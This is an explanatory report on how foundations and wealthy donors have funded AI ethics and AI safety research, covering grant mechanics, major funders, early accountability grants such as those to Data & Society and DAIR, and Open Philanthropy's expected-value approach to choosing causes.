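# Who Pays for AI Ethics and AI Safety: Philanthropic Funding and the Disputes over It

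## Two research communities and how foundation money works

The independent nonprofits whose research on the harms and dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) reaches newspapers and legislatures depend largely on foundations and wealthy individuals. Governments and universities also pay for some of this research, and AI companies do a good deal of it in-house. Since the mid-2010s, foundations and wealthy donors have helped build two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety. Each has its own funders, and the two have argued publicly over priorities, influence and each other's funding.

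### The two camps

AI ethics, which its practitioners also call AI accountability work, is research and advocacy on harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Its scholars draw on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. According to Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), they see a biased system as the product of an unequal society, which a better algorithm alone will not fix, so they push for regulation and for giving the people affected a say. The AI Now Institute, founded in 2017, works on commercial surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company forced her out in 2020, started the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) a year later. She wanted its research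 to start from communities and be independent of large technology firms, according to DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021). Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against facial recognition. Work by Gebru and Buolamwini on racial and gender bias helped persuade Amazon and IBM to pull back from that technology in 2020, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023).

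AI safety is research and advocacy on severe risks from advanced AI: loss of control over systems more capable than their makers, catastrophic misuse, and human extinction. Much of the work is technical, and safety researchers tend to look for badly specified objectives where ethics scholars look for unjust institutions. The oldest AI safety organisation is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set it up in 2000 to hasten smarter-than-human AI, but within a few years they turned it to the problem of giving such AI human values. It now argues for stopping development altogether. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also does research, but its *About us* page gives as much space to field-building, meaning the fellowships, competitions, teaching materials and free computing that help create a research community. METR (Model Evaluation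 and Threat Research) tests the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Many early safety donors came from effective altruism, a movement that directs giving to the causes it judges to do the most good per dollar.

Many people who work in the area dislike this division. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, use it but warn that it mischaracterises many individuals and organisations. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, in *Views on AI Aren’t Binary — They’re Plural*, call the binary false because the communities overlap and people hold far more than two positions on AI. The overlap is visible on the organisations' own pages, where AI Now has a senior adviser for "Safety and Security" and CAIS lists training AIs to behave morally among its projects.

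It is harder to say how many people work on both sides. Roytburg and Miller counted the safety and ethics keywords in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and labelled an author "mixed" if their work contained both kinds. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% were mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that 83.1% of collaborations stay inside one camp, and they do not reconcile the two figures. Perhaps the second figure leaves out links that run through mixed authors, in which case it describes only collaborations among authors who were not mixed. The 51% probably overstates how many people work on both, because a single keyword from the other list could be enough to change an author's label.

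The subject matter overlaps more clearly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers focused on injustice and tangible harm and the safety papers on risks from future capabilities, but both often discussed transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. "The ethics camp" and "the safety camp" are therefore useful names for two clusters of institutions, though they don't reliably indicate what any one researcher believes. Institutions matter most for a study of funding because donors fund them.

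Some donors pay charities and scientists to use AI, for example in drug discovery or climate forecasting, and this giving belongs to neither camp. Campos and Schiff distinguish this "AI-as-a-tool" philanthropy from philanthropy that treats AI itself as the problem. Journalists often don't make this distinction. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's article, for example, puts "technology for good" and "ethical A.I." under one heading. A large reported total for AI philanthropy may therefore include very little money for either camp.

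### How the money reaches researchers

An endowed foundation spends the investment returns from a fortune that its founder set aside, often generations ago. US law requires such foundations to spend about 5% of their endowment each year, a rule that the National Center for Family Philanthropy (NCFP) calls "the 5-Percent Payout". The Ford Foundation has an endowment of $16 billion, so it must spend roughly $800 million a year across all its causes, of which AI is one. Foundations must also file a yearly tax return, Form 990-PF, which lists their grants and is available to anyone who asks, according to NCFP's *The 990-PF in a Nutshell*.

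Trustees approve budgets, but programme officers mostly choose who gets the grants. They are salaried specialists who look for organisations, read proposals, recommend sums and later recommend whether to renew or end the funding. Eric Sears does this work on AI at the MacArthur Foundation. In a small field, the judgement of as few as three people can decide whether an institute opens. Open Philanthropy, which funds much of the safety camp, was unusually open about how its decisions were made. On its page about an early grant to MIRI, it explained that "we" meant mainly the opinions of two programme officers and the executive director.

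Living donors can act within weeks and don't need a board's consent, but they can also lose interest or lose their fortunes. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna are the main source of Open Philanthropy's money. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, pays for safety grants from his own fortune. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk.

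Two legal forms make such giving harder to trace. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, called the sponsor. According to the IRS, the US tax authority, the sponsor has legal control of the money once the donor pays in, and the donor keeps the privilege of advising where it goes. The sponsor's tax return lists the grant as the sponsor's own, so outsiders usually cannot tell whose advice was behind it. The other form is the limited liability company, or LLC, an ordinary company that a donor uses for philanthropy. It can make grants, buy shares in a start-up or pay for political campaigning, and it does not file the public return that a foundation must file. Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, pairs an LLC with a foundation.

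In regranting, a donor lets someone else decide where the money goes. METR lists support of this kind from pooled funds at Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, and from grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs mostly on Tallinn's money. On the ethics side, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pay into a common fund called Humanity AI, which has awarded DAIR $500,000. MacArthur also supports DAIR directly, with $800,000 in 2025 according to MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*. If MacArthur's total includes its payment into the pool, adding the pool's grants to that total counts some dollars twice.

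Grants also differ in how recipients may spend them. An organisation may spend a general support grant as it sees fit, on rent, salaries or a change of plan, while a project grant pays for a stated task. AI Now reports that its foundation money is generally not tied to specific projects, and *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a general support grant from Open Philanthropy. By contrast, Humanity AI set aside $3 million for one project, AI Civics, led by the research institute Data & Society. General support leaves more of the agenda with the researchers, though an institute that hopes for renewal will keep its funder in mind with either kind of grant.

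### Pledge, commitment, payment

"Funding" can mean three different sums, and people who compare the camps often confuse them. A pledge is a public promise to give money. A commitment is money the funder has approved for a named recipient. A payment is money that has left the funder's account.

Suppose a foundation announces a $3 million pledge for AI accountability in November 2024. In March 2025 it approves a commitment of $900,000 over three years to one institute, and it then makes payments of $400,000 in 2025, $300,000 in 2026 and $200,000 in 2027. A reporter who collects announcements will enter $3 million under 2024. Someone using the foundation's grants database will enter $900,000 under 2025, and an accountant using its tax returns will enter each payment under the year it was made. For 2026, the reporter and the database user will show nothing and the accountant will show $300,000,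 even though all three are working from accurate records.

The same is true of real grant records. *The AI Now Institute*, a page from Luminate, the digital-rights funder in the Omidyar group, lists $1.5 million under "Amount committed" for 2017, with a term of 44 months, or about $409,000 a year if spread evenly. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $8 million for named organisations and $10 million for an open call that had yet to begin. By the definitions above, the fund had committed $8 million and pledged the rest. Tax returns are a more reliable guide to payments because their figure for grants paid, as defined in IRS's *SOI Tax Stats*, covers money paid out during the year. However, they appear late and omit donors who give through LLCs.

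The distinction matters most when a field is growing fast, because commitments then far exceed payments. Comparing one camp's commitments with the other's payments would exaggerate or hide the difference in their funding.

### The main funders

In the table, "by" before a year means that a grant is documented for that year, but earlier grants may exist. The third column shows which community each funder's AI grants mainly support, though several funders have also paid for work in the other.

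| Funder | Source of the fortune | Camp mainly funded | AI giving began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | Ford Motor Company | Ethics | By 2021 |
| MacArthur Foundation | Insurance and Florida property | Ethics | By 2021 |
| Open Society Foundations | George Soros's hedge fund | Ethics | By 2021 |
| Omidyar Network and Luminate | eBay | Ethics | 2017 |
| Knight Foundation | Newspapers | Ethics | 2017 |
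| Hewlett Foundation | Hewlett-Packard | Ethics | 2017 |
| Mozilla Foundation | Firefox browser, chiefly fees from search engines | Ethics | By 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since November 2025) | Facebook shares of Moskovitz and Tuna | Safety | 2016, as a programme |
| Jaan Tallinn | Skype, later technology investments | Safety | Early 2010s |
| Future of Life Institute | Gifts, first from Elon Musk, later from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network | Safety | 2015 |
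| FTX | Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange | Safety | 2022 |

The Chronicle of Philanthropy concluded from the grants it surveyed in 2023 that technology billionaires mostly fund AI's promise, while foundations without technology money attend to its dangers. The Chronicle discloses that it receives financial support from Ford, MacArthur, Open Society and Hewlett. Its rule fits Ford and MacArthur, but it fits Omidyar, Hewlett and Mozilla less well, because their money came from technology and they funded accountability work anyway. The Chronicle itself noted Musk and Moskovitz as exceptions on the safety side. The two groups of funders differ more clearly in age. Every safety fortune in the table belongs to people who made it in the internet era and were still directing it when the grants began. The ethics funders are mostly older institutions with boards, endowments and staff who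 had long worked on civil rights or the press before they turned to algorithms.

### What the quarrel is about

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of their most advanced systems for at least six months. Ethics researchers replied that the letter focused on speculative risks and ignored harms already happening. Bristow and colleagues write that this exchange made a wider public aware of the two camps. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see the camps as competing for scarce resources, including funding. Roytburg and Miller list separate funding streams among the things that keep the camps apart, though their data cover only co-authorships, not grants. Critics have made three claims about the money.

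The first claim, known as crowding out, is that donors' enthusiasm for safety took money, people and attention that would otherwise have gone to ethics work. Roytburg and Miller call a version of this the distraction argument.

Another claim is that funders set each camp's research agenda by choosing what to pay for and which grants to renew, so a change of donors would change the research.

Funding can also affect a camp's credibility, because people may treat the source of its money as a reason to distrust its conclusions. AI Now and METR both refuse money from AI companies, so people in each camp evidently expect outsiders to reason this way.

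## How foundations built the AI accountability field, 2014–2020

A foundation that wants research on a problem no one specialises in yet has to help create the specialists. Much of the ethics camp grew out of this kind of field-building. It usually starts when a programme officer notices a problem, often because the foundation's existing grantees keep running into it. The foundation pays for meetings between people who would not otherwise meet, and for a few early reports that describe the problem in terms an editor or a legislator can use. If some of those people want to start an organisation, the foundation gives it general support so it can hire staff and keep going between projects. The foundation then funds people who put the research to use, such as fellows, lawyers who need it for a case, and newsrooms that can investigate the companies and agencies involved.

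The AI accountability field followed this order only roughly. Fellowships began around the same time as the first meetings, and one foundation committed more than a million dollars to a single institute at the start.

### The first grants

In July 2014 the Ford Foundation approved $50,000 for Data & Society, a new research institute in New York founded by the technology scholar danah boyd, and in November it approved another $100,000. Ford wanted both grants to bring civil rights leaders, technologists and researchers together to work on what new uses of data meant for criminal justice, education, employment, finance, housing and health. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid the institute to run a workshop on the social and ethical side of big data, according to Sloan's *Data & Society Research Institute*. Neither foundation used the term AI to describe these grants.

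MacArthur moved faster. Its grant database page, *Data & Society Research Institute*, lists two grants for 2014. The larger, $875,000 over three and a half years, paid for work on privacy and trust intended to help Connected Learning, MacArthur's approach to educating young people with digital media. The other, $400,000, paid for a study of "intelligent systems", software that makes decisions in place of human managers in fields such as medicine, finance and security. MacArthur was therefore funding research very close to AI accountability in 2014, though it gave the same institute more than twice as much through an education programme.

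Inside Philanthropy's *A New Think Tank on Data and Society* named Gates, Omidyar and Ford as funders alongside MacArthur, and Data & Society's published funder list adds Sloan and the Knight Foundation for 2014. With six foundations funding it in its first year, the institute did not depend on any one of them to survive. The next year MacArthur gave it $25,000 to write two papers on who controls public debate when algorithms select what people see, which was typical of the grants that funded early reports.

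### NetGain

On 11 February 2015, the Ford, Knight, MacArthur, Mozilla and Open Society foundations met at Ford's headquarters in New York to launch the NetGain Partnership. Knight Foundation's *Leading Foundations Join Together to Launch Initiative* (2015) promised a joint set of technology principles and a series of challenges to fund digital innovation. According to the NetGain Partnership, the five had never formally worked together on digital questions.

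Zuckerman (2015), in *Helping Launch the NetGain Challenge*, describes preparing the launch over six months with Ford's president, Darren Walker; Walker's colleague Jenny Toomey; and John Palfrey, who then ran a boarding school in Massachusetts. Palfrey later became president of MacArthur, where he approved of and publicly defended grants to AI's critics.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Grant Makers Seek a More Web-Savvy Nonprofit World* (2016) put the five partners' first-year total at more than $18 million. They gave only $1.25 million of this jointly, in five grants of $250,000, including one each to Harvard's Technology Science Research Network, Code for America, the Media Democracy Fund and New America's Open Technology Institute. Philanthropy New York's *Ford, Open Society and Others Join in Support of Public Interest Tech* (2016) attributes the other $17 million to grants that the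 members made separately. They may have planned many of those grants anyway, so $1.25 million is a better measure of what the partnership added.

Little of the money was for AI. The foundations wanted to strengthen what they called public interest technology, in which people with technical skills work for governments and nonprofits. According to the MacArthur Foundation, the $18 million supported fellowships that brought technologists into journalism, science and public policy, along with a programme on how technology affects civil rights and consumer protection. Ford and Mozilla also ran their own fellowship. Mozilla's *Open Web Fellows*, a report on the fellowship's first year, describes threats to the internet as often "veiled threats to civil rights". In 2019 New America, Ford and Hewlett started the Public Interest Technology University Network with 21 colleges and universities to promote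 the same idea in higher education.

NetGain mattered to AI accountability mainly because it got programme officers at rival institutions used to working together and gave them a shared way of talking about technology. Three of its five founders, Ford, MacArthur and Open Society, funded DAIR in 2021. This suggests that NetGain helped bring them together, though they might have come together anyway.

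### General support for new organisations

After its first two grants to Data & Society, MacArthur began giving the institute general support, with $400,000 in 2016, $600,000 in 2018 and $900,000 in 2020. Between these grants, it gave smaller amounts for specific projects, including $41,000 to study wage and price discrimination by ride-hailing companies in New York, $12,000 for a workshop of artists and technologists of colour, and $10,000 for meetings about the institute's own future. MacArthur committed about $3.3 million to the institute from 2014 to 2020, of which $1.9 million was general support.

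The institute's stated purpose changed over the same years. In 2016 the MacArthur Foundation described it as taking no particular position on the issues it studied and trying to ensure that policymakers had an informed debate. By 2018 its first objective was to challenge existing narratives about the purpose and power of technology. This change is weak evidence that funders steer research, because it followed a general support grant, which left the institute free to choose its own work. Foundations also usually base their descriptions of grantees on what the applicants propose.

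Upturn, a Washington nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, was already operating when the large grants arrived. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Grant Search*, MacArthur gave it $750,000 in 2017 to expand its work, especially on AI, and the same amount again in 2020. The 2017 grant was general support, and so legally unrestricted, but MacArthur still listed what it expected: research reports, statements of principles that several organisations would sign, scholarly articles and discussions with the companies developing AI.

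The Ford Foundation approved $2.3 million for Upturn in August 2018 under BUILD, a programme that combines general support with money to strengthen the grantee organisation. It added $750,000 in May 2019.

The Algorithmic Justice League started with much less. In April 2020 the Ford Foundation approved $121,330 in general support for the League's campaigns about the risks of AI. A search of Ford's database for the League as recipient will miss this grant, because Ford paid it to YarnLabs. Young projects often lack charitable status, so an established nonprofit, called a fiscal sponsor, receives the money and does the accounts. Ford's records show that a second grant, of $570,000 in May 2021, went through the New Venture Fund. It covered five years and was worth slightly less per year than the first.

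The table gives commitments, not payments. The last column divides each sum evenly over the length of the grant.

| Recipient | Funder | Approved | Sum | Length | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data & Society | Ford Foundation | July and November 2014 | $150,000 | 16 months | $113,000 |
| Data & Society | MacArthur Foundation | 2014 (privacy and learning) | $875,000 | 42 months | $250,000 |
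| Data & Society | MacArthur Foundation | 2014 (intelligent systems) | $400,000 | 28 months | $171,000 |
| Data & Society | MacArthur Foundation | 2016 | $400,000 | 2 years | $200,000 |
| Data & Society | MacArthur Foundation | 2018 | $600,000 | 2 years | $300,000 |
| Data & Society | MacArthur Foundation | 2020 | $900,000 | 3 years | $300,000 |
| Upturn | MacArthur Foundation | 2017 | $750,000 | 3 years | $250,000 |
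| Upturn | Ford Foundation | 2018, increased 2019 | $3,050,000 | 4 years | $763,000 |
| Upturn | MacArthur Foundation | 2020 | $750,000 | 3 years | $250,000 |
| AI Now | Luminate | 2017 | $1,500,000 | 44 months | $409,000 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | 2020 | $121,330 | 1 year | $121,000 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford Foundation | 2021 | $570,000 | 5 years | $114,000 |

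Several hundred thousand dollars a year pays for a handful of researchers. These organisations were small enough that a single grant the size of Upturn's could change what one of them was able to do.

### The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative

The largest single effort of the period was a fund for research on AI in the public interest, which a group of donors announced in January 2017. Its two academic homes were the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. MIT News' *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative* gave the total as $27 million, and TechCrunch (2017) repeated the figure that July. *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (Etulain, Barry and Horváth, 2022), the fund's closing review, counted $26 million: $10 million each from Luminate and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, $5 million from Knight and $1 million from Hewlett.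 The Berkman Klein Center's launch announcement named these donors and added "and more", so the $1 million difference probably came from a smaller donor that the review left out.

By 2022 the fund had awarded $23,325,884. Harvard's centre received $8.3 million over three years and the Media Lab $6.2 million over two, so the two hosts received 62% of the total. Another 29 grants, worth $8.1 million, went to organisations that the director or the two centres already knew. The fund offered only $750,000, about 3%, through open competition, in a 2019 call for projects on AI and the news.

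The founders wanted to decide quickly, with what the evaluators call a "Silicon Valley mindset". The fund announced its first $7.6 million in July 2017, three months before it had a steering committee. The committee had 18 members, six of whom could vote, and it hired Tim Hwang as director. This approach distributed money quickly at a time when, as Martin Tisné of Luminate recalled, the field "hadn't taken shape at all". It also favored well-connected American universities. Academic institutions received 80% of the funding, and only six of the 39 grantees worked outside the United States.

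At Harvard, the Initiative funded a symposium on AI and inclusion, with more than 170 participants from over 40 countries, and a forum that taught state attorneys general and their staff about privacy, cybersecurity and AI. Harvard researchers also built a public database of the risk assessment tools that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a hearing. At MIT, the Initiative supported the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and Gobo, a tool that let users control how their social media posts were filtered for them. MIT's part of the Initiative was later accused of serving technology companies. The Media Lab's director, Joi Ito, resigned in 2019 over the lab's ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

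"Ethics and governance" covered many subjects. After the Brexit vote and the 2016 American election, donors worried about false information online, and many of the smaller grants reflect this. Harvard's Shorenstein Center received $700,000 for work on media manipulation, and the University of Regina received $275,000 for experiments on why people share false news. Other grants paid for studies of autonomous weapons and Chinese technology policy. GovAI, a research centre closer to the safety camp, received $250,000 for surveys of what AI experts expected. Considerably less than the full $23 million therefore went to research on discrimination and surveillance.

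#### Courts, newsrooms and a conference

Some smaller grants best show the later stages of field-building. The Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) received $500,000 and used part of it to hire a lawyer for its campaign against government use of face recognition. The campaign helped win local bans in seven towns and cities by the ACLU's count, or eight by the evaluators'. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, received $235,000 and filed briefs arguing that defendants must be able to examine software that produces evidence against them. A federal court in Pennsylvania agreed and ordered the maker of a DNA-analysis program to show its code to the defence.

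AI Now received $662,000 from the Initiative, in addition to the $1.5 million that Luminate had committed to it directly. Luminate also supplied more than a third of the Initiative's money. AI Now's researchers developed the algorithmic impact assessment, a review that a public agency carries out before it relies on an automated system. Canada's government then proposed to require one for every such system its departments used.

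The Initiative gave *The Markup*, a new publication that investigates how powerful institutions use technology, $750,000 in startup funding. By April 2019 *The Markup* had raised $25 million. The Initiative's grant was about 3% of that, so it helped mainly by coming early, before *The Markup* had articles to show other donors. The Initiative also paid *The Seattle Times* $125,000 for a year of reporting on AI, and the Argentine fact-checking site Chequeado $75,000 for eight investigations into AI in schools, courts, workplaces and elsewhere. The City University of New York spent $100,000 on fellowships that taught journalists from community and ethnic media to investigate AI systems.

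One of the smallest grants may have done the most for the field. Cornell received $166,714 for FAT ML, a small annual workshop on fairness and accountability that met alongside the main machine learning conferences. The organisers used the money to turn it into a separate conference, now called FAccT, under the Association for Computing Machinery. They told the evaluators that the big conferences had helped to make the subject respectable in technical fields that had not taken it seriously. The organisers are not neutral, but FAccT did outlast the grant and gave computer scientists and social scientists a regular place to publish together.

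#### The closing report

The Miami Foundation, which managed the fund's money, hired the consultancy Caribou Digital in August 2021 to find out what the Initiative had achieved. Etulain and colleagues reported in May 2022 that the grantees had produced more than 250 publications and over a dozen software products. About one in three grantees could identify policymakers or companies that had used their work, and about one in four linked their work to a change in policy or practice. Seven grantees, which had received $1.4 million in total, reported no effect beyond their own papers and prototypes.

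These proportions rest mostly on what grantees said about themselves. Eight of the 37 organisations that received the survey answered it, and only two of the 30 interviews were with outside organisations. The evaluators acknowledge that they measured few of the effects they described. The evidence also varies in quality. Amazon published an article crediting a paper by Initiative-funded Oxford researchers for a bias test it added to its cloud service, and a company has little reason to give such credit falsely. Harvard's claim to have influenced the AI principles that 42 countries adopted through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development is much harder to check, because many advisers contributed to them.

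Citations are a more independent measure. In a random sample of 45 academic papers, a third had at least 100 citations and almost a third had five or fewer, which is respectable for a subject that barely existed when the grants began.

The Initiative's $26 million funded a good deal of research and several lasting institutions, but the evaluators were less sure that it had built a community. Although Harvard and MIT had promised to bring the field under "a common roof", nobody organised regular contact among the grantees, and the two centres did not keep working together. The Initiative had no written account of how its grants were meant to lead to change until the evaluators reconstructed one at the end. They advised future funders to write one at the start, to survey the field before choosing grantees, and to consider limiting how many grants go to any one type of institution or country.

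### Why these foundations came to algorithms

Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar and Open Society did not set out to fund AI research. Algorithms turned up in problems they were already working on.

The Ford Foundation's concern was inequality. It places its Technology and Society programme under "Challenging Inequality", beside programmes on disability rights and on gender, racial and ethnic justice. In its programme description, reproduced by the grants directory Granted AI, Ford says digital technologies can spread learning and justice but amplify inequality about as often. The 2014 grants to Data & Society fit this view. Ford first brought in civil rights leaders, and the sectors it listed are the ones in which American civil rights groups had fought discrimination for decades.

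Since 2015 the MacArthur Foundation has awarded $381.5 million to reduce the number of people in local jails and address racial disparities in local justice systems. Courts were then using risk scores to help decide whom to jail before trial, and in 2016 ProPublica reported racial bias in one such tool. MacArthur's jail programme gave it good reason to care whether the software was fair. The foundation's *Advancing Equity and Justice in the Governance of Technology* presents Upturn's work as addressing similar concerns, including police copying the contents of people's phones and secretive software that can deprive people of an apartment, a job or public aid.

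Omidyar's organisations were more sympathetic to the technology industry. Anamitra Deb of Omidyar Network told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it wanted regulation that left room for innovation but held companies publicly accountable. The network funded nonprofits that used AI for science and others that campaigned for privacy and regulation. This helps explain why Luminate was comfortable sharing a fund with Hoffman, a technology investor who believes that AI can improve humanity. Their agreed mission, to protect fairness, human autonomy and justice as AI develops, was broad enough for both to support.

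Open Society's interest in AI accountability grew out of its concern with democracy and the abuse of power. George Soros named his foundations after Karl Popper's idea of a society in which citizens can criticise and replace their rulers. In a description of NetGain reprinted by Nonprofit Quarterly, the partners warned that the internet could help a few people to control others and suppress legitimate speech. When DAIR opened, Open Society's president, Mark Malloch-Brown, called for accountability from the beginning of AI projects.

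These foundations came to AI through their existing programmes, so they asked some questions about it and not others. A programme officer who worked on jails had an obvious reason to fund a study of risk scores, but it is harder to see which of these programmes would have funded research on whether people could lose control of a future machine. This history partly explains the ethics camp's attention to present harm, although scholars such as Buolamwini and Gebru had chosen their subjects before they received these grants. The funding allowed such scholars to pursue those subjects full-time, outside companies.

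### DAIR

Gebru was already well known when she opened DAIR on 2 December 2021, so foundations did not need to fund a workshop or pilot study first to learn what she would do. The Ford Foundation had approved $1 million in core support that October, to last until March 2024. MacArthur gave another $1 million over two years for any part of DAIR's operations, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Code for Science and Society*, a page named after DAIR's fiscal sponsor. Ford's grant to DAIR was twenty times the $50,000 it had given to start Data & Society in 2014, and it put no conditions on DAIR's research, whereas the earlier grant was for a set task.

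DAIR raised $3.7 million in total. The Chronicle of Philanthropy names Ford, MacArthur, the Kapor Center, Open Society and the Rockefeller Foundation as donors. DAIR's launch announcement and Code for Science & Society both listed the other four but not Rockefeller, which Tech Brew (2021) included six days later. Rockefeller may have joined late or preferred to be announced separately. Ford's and MacArthur's records confirm $2 million of the total, so the other three must have supplied about $1.7 million between them.

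The donors' statements at the launch resembled what Ford had written in 2014. Allison Scott, who ran the Kapor Center, spoke about biased algorithms in employment, policing, housing, health and civic participation. Palfrey, by then at MacArthur, stressed research free of corporate constraints.

Gebru was wary of philanthropy as well as of technology companies. In a *Guardian* opinion article quoted by Tech Brew, she wrote that the technology leaders who push out people like her also control big philanthropy, and that antagonising a potential funder would risk her colleagues' jobs as well as her own. DAIR therefore planned to earn a growing share of its income from consulting on AI ethics.

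## Choosing causes by expected value: Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving

Ford, MacArthur and Open Society began funding work on algorithms through programmes they already ran. Open Philanthropy had no such programmes, so its staff looked for causes to fund. Since 2012 they have investigated hundreds, from traffic safety to geomagnetic storms, and AI risk was one of the few they chose.

The organisation began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Tuna had left her job as a newspaper reporter in 2011 to work on the couple's giving. According to Forbes India, she interviewed hundreds of experts over a year, and many told her to fund whatever she felt passionate about. She rejected this advice, arguing that most large donors come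 from wealthy and healthy surroundings and would overlook the people who need help most if they all followed their feelings.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Tuna and her colleagues settled on three criteria for choosing a cause. Importance is the number of individuals a problem affects and how badly it affects them. Neglectedness is how little money and attention the problem gets from others, which matters because the first dollars into a field usually achieve more than later ones. Tractability is whether more money could bring progress.

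Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* illustrates neglectedness with two diseases. Cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but receives about 100 times as much research money, so cancer research gets roughly 12 times as much money per death. A donor who cares equally about both sets of patients should therefore look at tuberculosis first, unless cancer research is much more likely to succeed.

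Staff begin with a few interviews and some background reading, a stage they call a shallow investigation. If a cause still looks promising, they review the literature, outline a strategy and sometimes make trial grants. The organisation launches a fund and hires someone to run it only after this second stage.

Neglectedness is the most disputed of the criteria. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is Neglectedness a Strong Predictor of Marginal Impact* points out that other funders may be avoiding a cause because they know something about it that the newcomer doesn't. Open Philanthropy recognized this risk and told its staff to learn a field thoroughly before assuming others had overlooked it. Its successor, Coefficient Giving, now puts more weight on importance and less on tractability, and it will enter a crowded field if the problem is big enough.

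### Hits-based giving

The criteria are a rough guide to expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Open Philanthropy explained the idea in April 2016 with two imaginary grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so the organisation would consider them equally good.

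Open Philanthropy called its approach "hits-based giving", comparing it to venture capital, where a few huge successes pay for many failures. It was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail. Its favourite precedent was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution and, by a common estimate, saved over a billion people from starvation. Another was Katharine McCormick, who paid for the early research behind the contraceptive pill when other funders would not. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that these examples may reflect survivorship bias, since failures get less attention.

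Philanthropists are well placed to take these risks because they don't answer to voters or shareholders. Open Philanthropy also concluded that it should not defer to expert opinion, seek consensus among many decision-makers or require strong evidence before making a grant. If a programme officer believed in an unusual idea, it could get money that a committee would have refused.

The organisation said openly that it did not put "extremely high weight" on avoiding conflicts of interest or echo chambers, because the people whose judgement its staff trusted most were often their friends. Holden Karnofsky, who approved grants jointly with Tuna, shared a house with people who had similar views on giving. He thought that barring friends from advising him or applying for money would exclude some of the best ideas. Staff had to disclose such ties to decision-makers, but from August 2017 the organisation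 stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the groups it funded, so outsiders could no longer check how far friendship and funding overlapped.

### How a guess decides the result

Suppose a funder has $10 million and two options. A health programme will certainly prevent 5,000 deaths. Research on AI safety might help avert a catastrophe that would kill one billion people. To compare them, the funder has to estimate three things about the research:

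- the chance that AI powerful enough to cause the catastrophe arrives within 20 years, say 10%
- the chance that such AI then causes it, say 5%
- the share of that danger the grant would remove, say one part in 500

Multiplying the first two estimates gives a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, or five million expected deaths. Research that removes one five-hundredth of that risk prevents 10,000 expected deaths, twice as many as the health programme. The research's lead depends on the first estimate, as the table shows.

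| Chance that powerful AI arrives within 20 years | Expected deaths prevented by the research | Deaths prevented by the health programme |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The other two estimates matter just as much. The share of the danger that a single grant removes is the hardest to defend, because there is no record of averted AI catastrophes to check it against. Errors in the three estimates also multiply, so the true answer is about 370 deaths prevented if each is three times too high, and 270,000 if each is three times too low.

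The odds are also far longer than in Open Philanthropy's example. The research grant has only a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. A venture capitalist who backs 100 companies, each with a one in ten chance of success, can expect about ten successes, but a funder who made 100 grants like this one would almost certainly have none. Defenders of such grants can reply that the field as a whole may have a good chance of success and that each grant contributes to it. That is reasonable, but it requires estimating the field's chances, which are no easier to measure.

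In *Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving acknowledges suspecting that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. It accepts this as a practical reason to prefer safer grants, even when a riskier one has a higher estimated expected value.

### The case for AI in 2016

Open Philanthropy's first AI funding was modest. In 2015 it helped pay for a Future of Life Institute grant competition funded mainly by a gift from Elon Musk. A panel of experts chose the winners, and Open Philanthropy would not have taken part if nontechnical staff had chosen them.

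On 6 May 2016 Open Philanthropy published its reasons for doing much more about the risks of advanced AI. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky made the case for funding in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published the same day, addressing the three criteria in turn.

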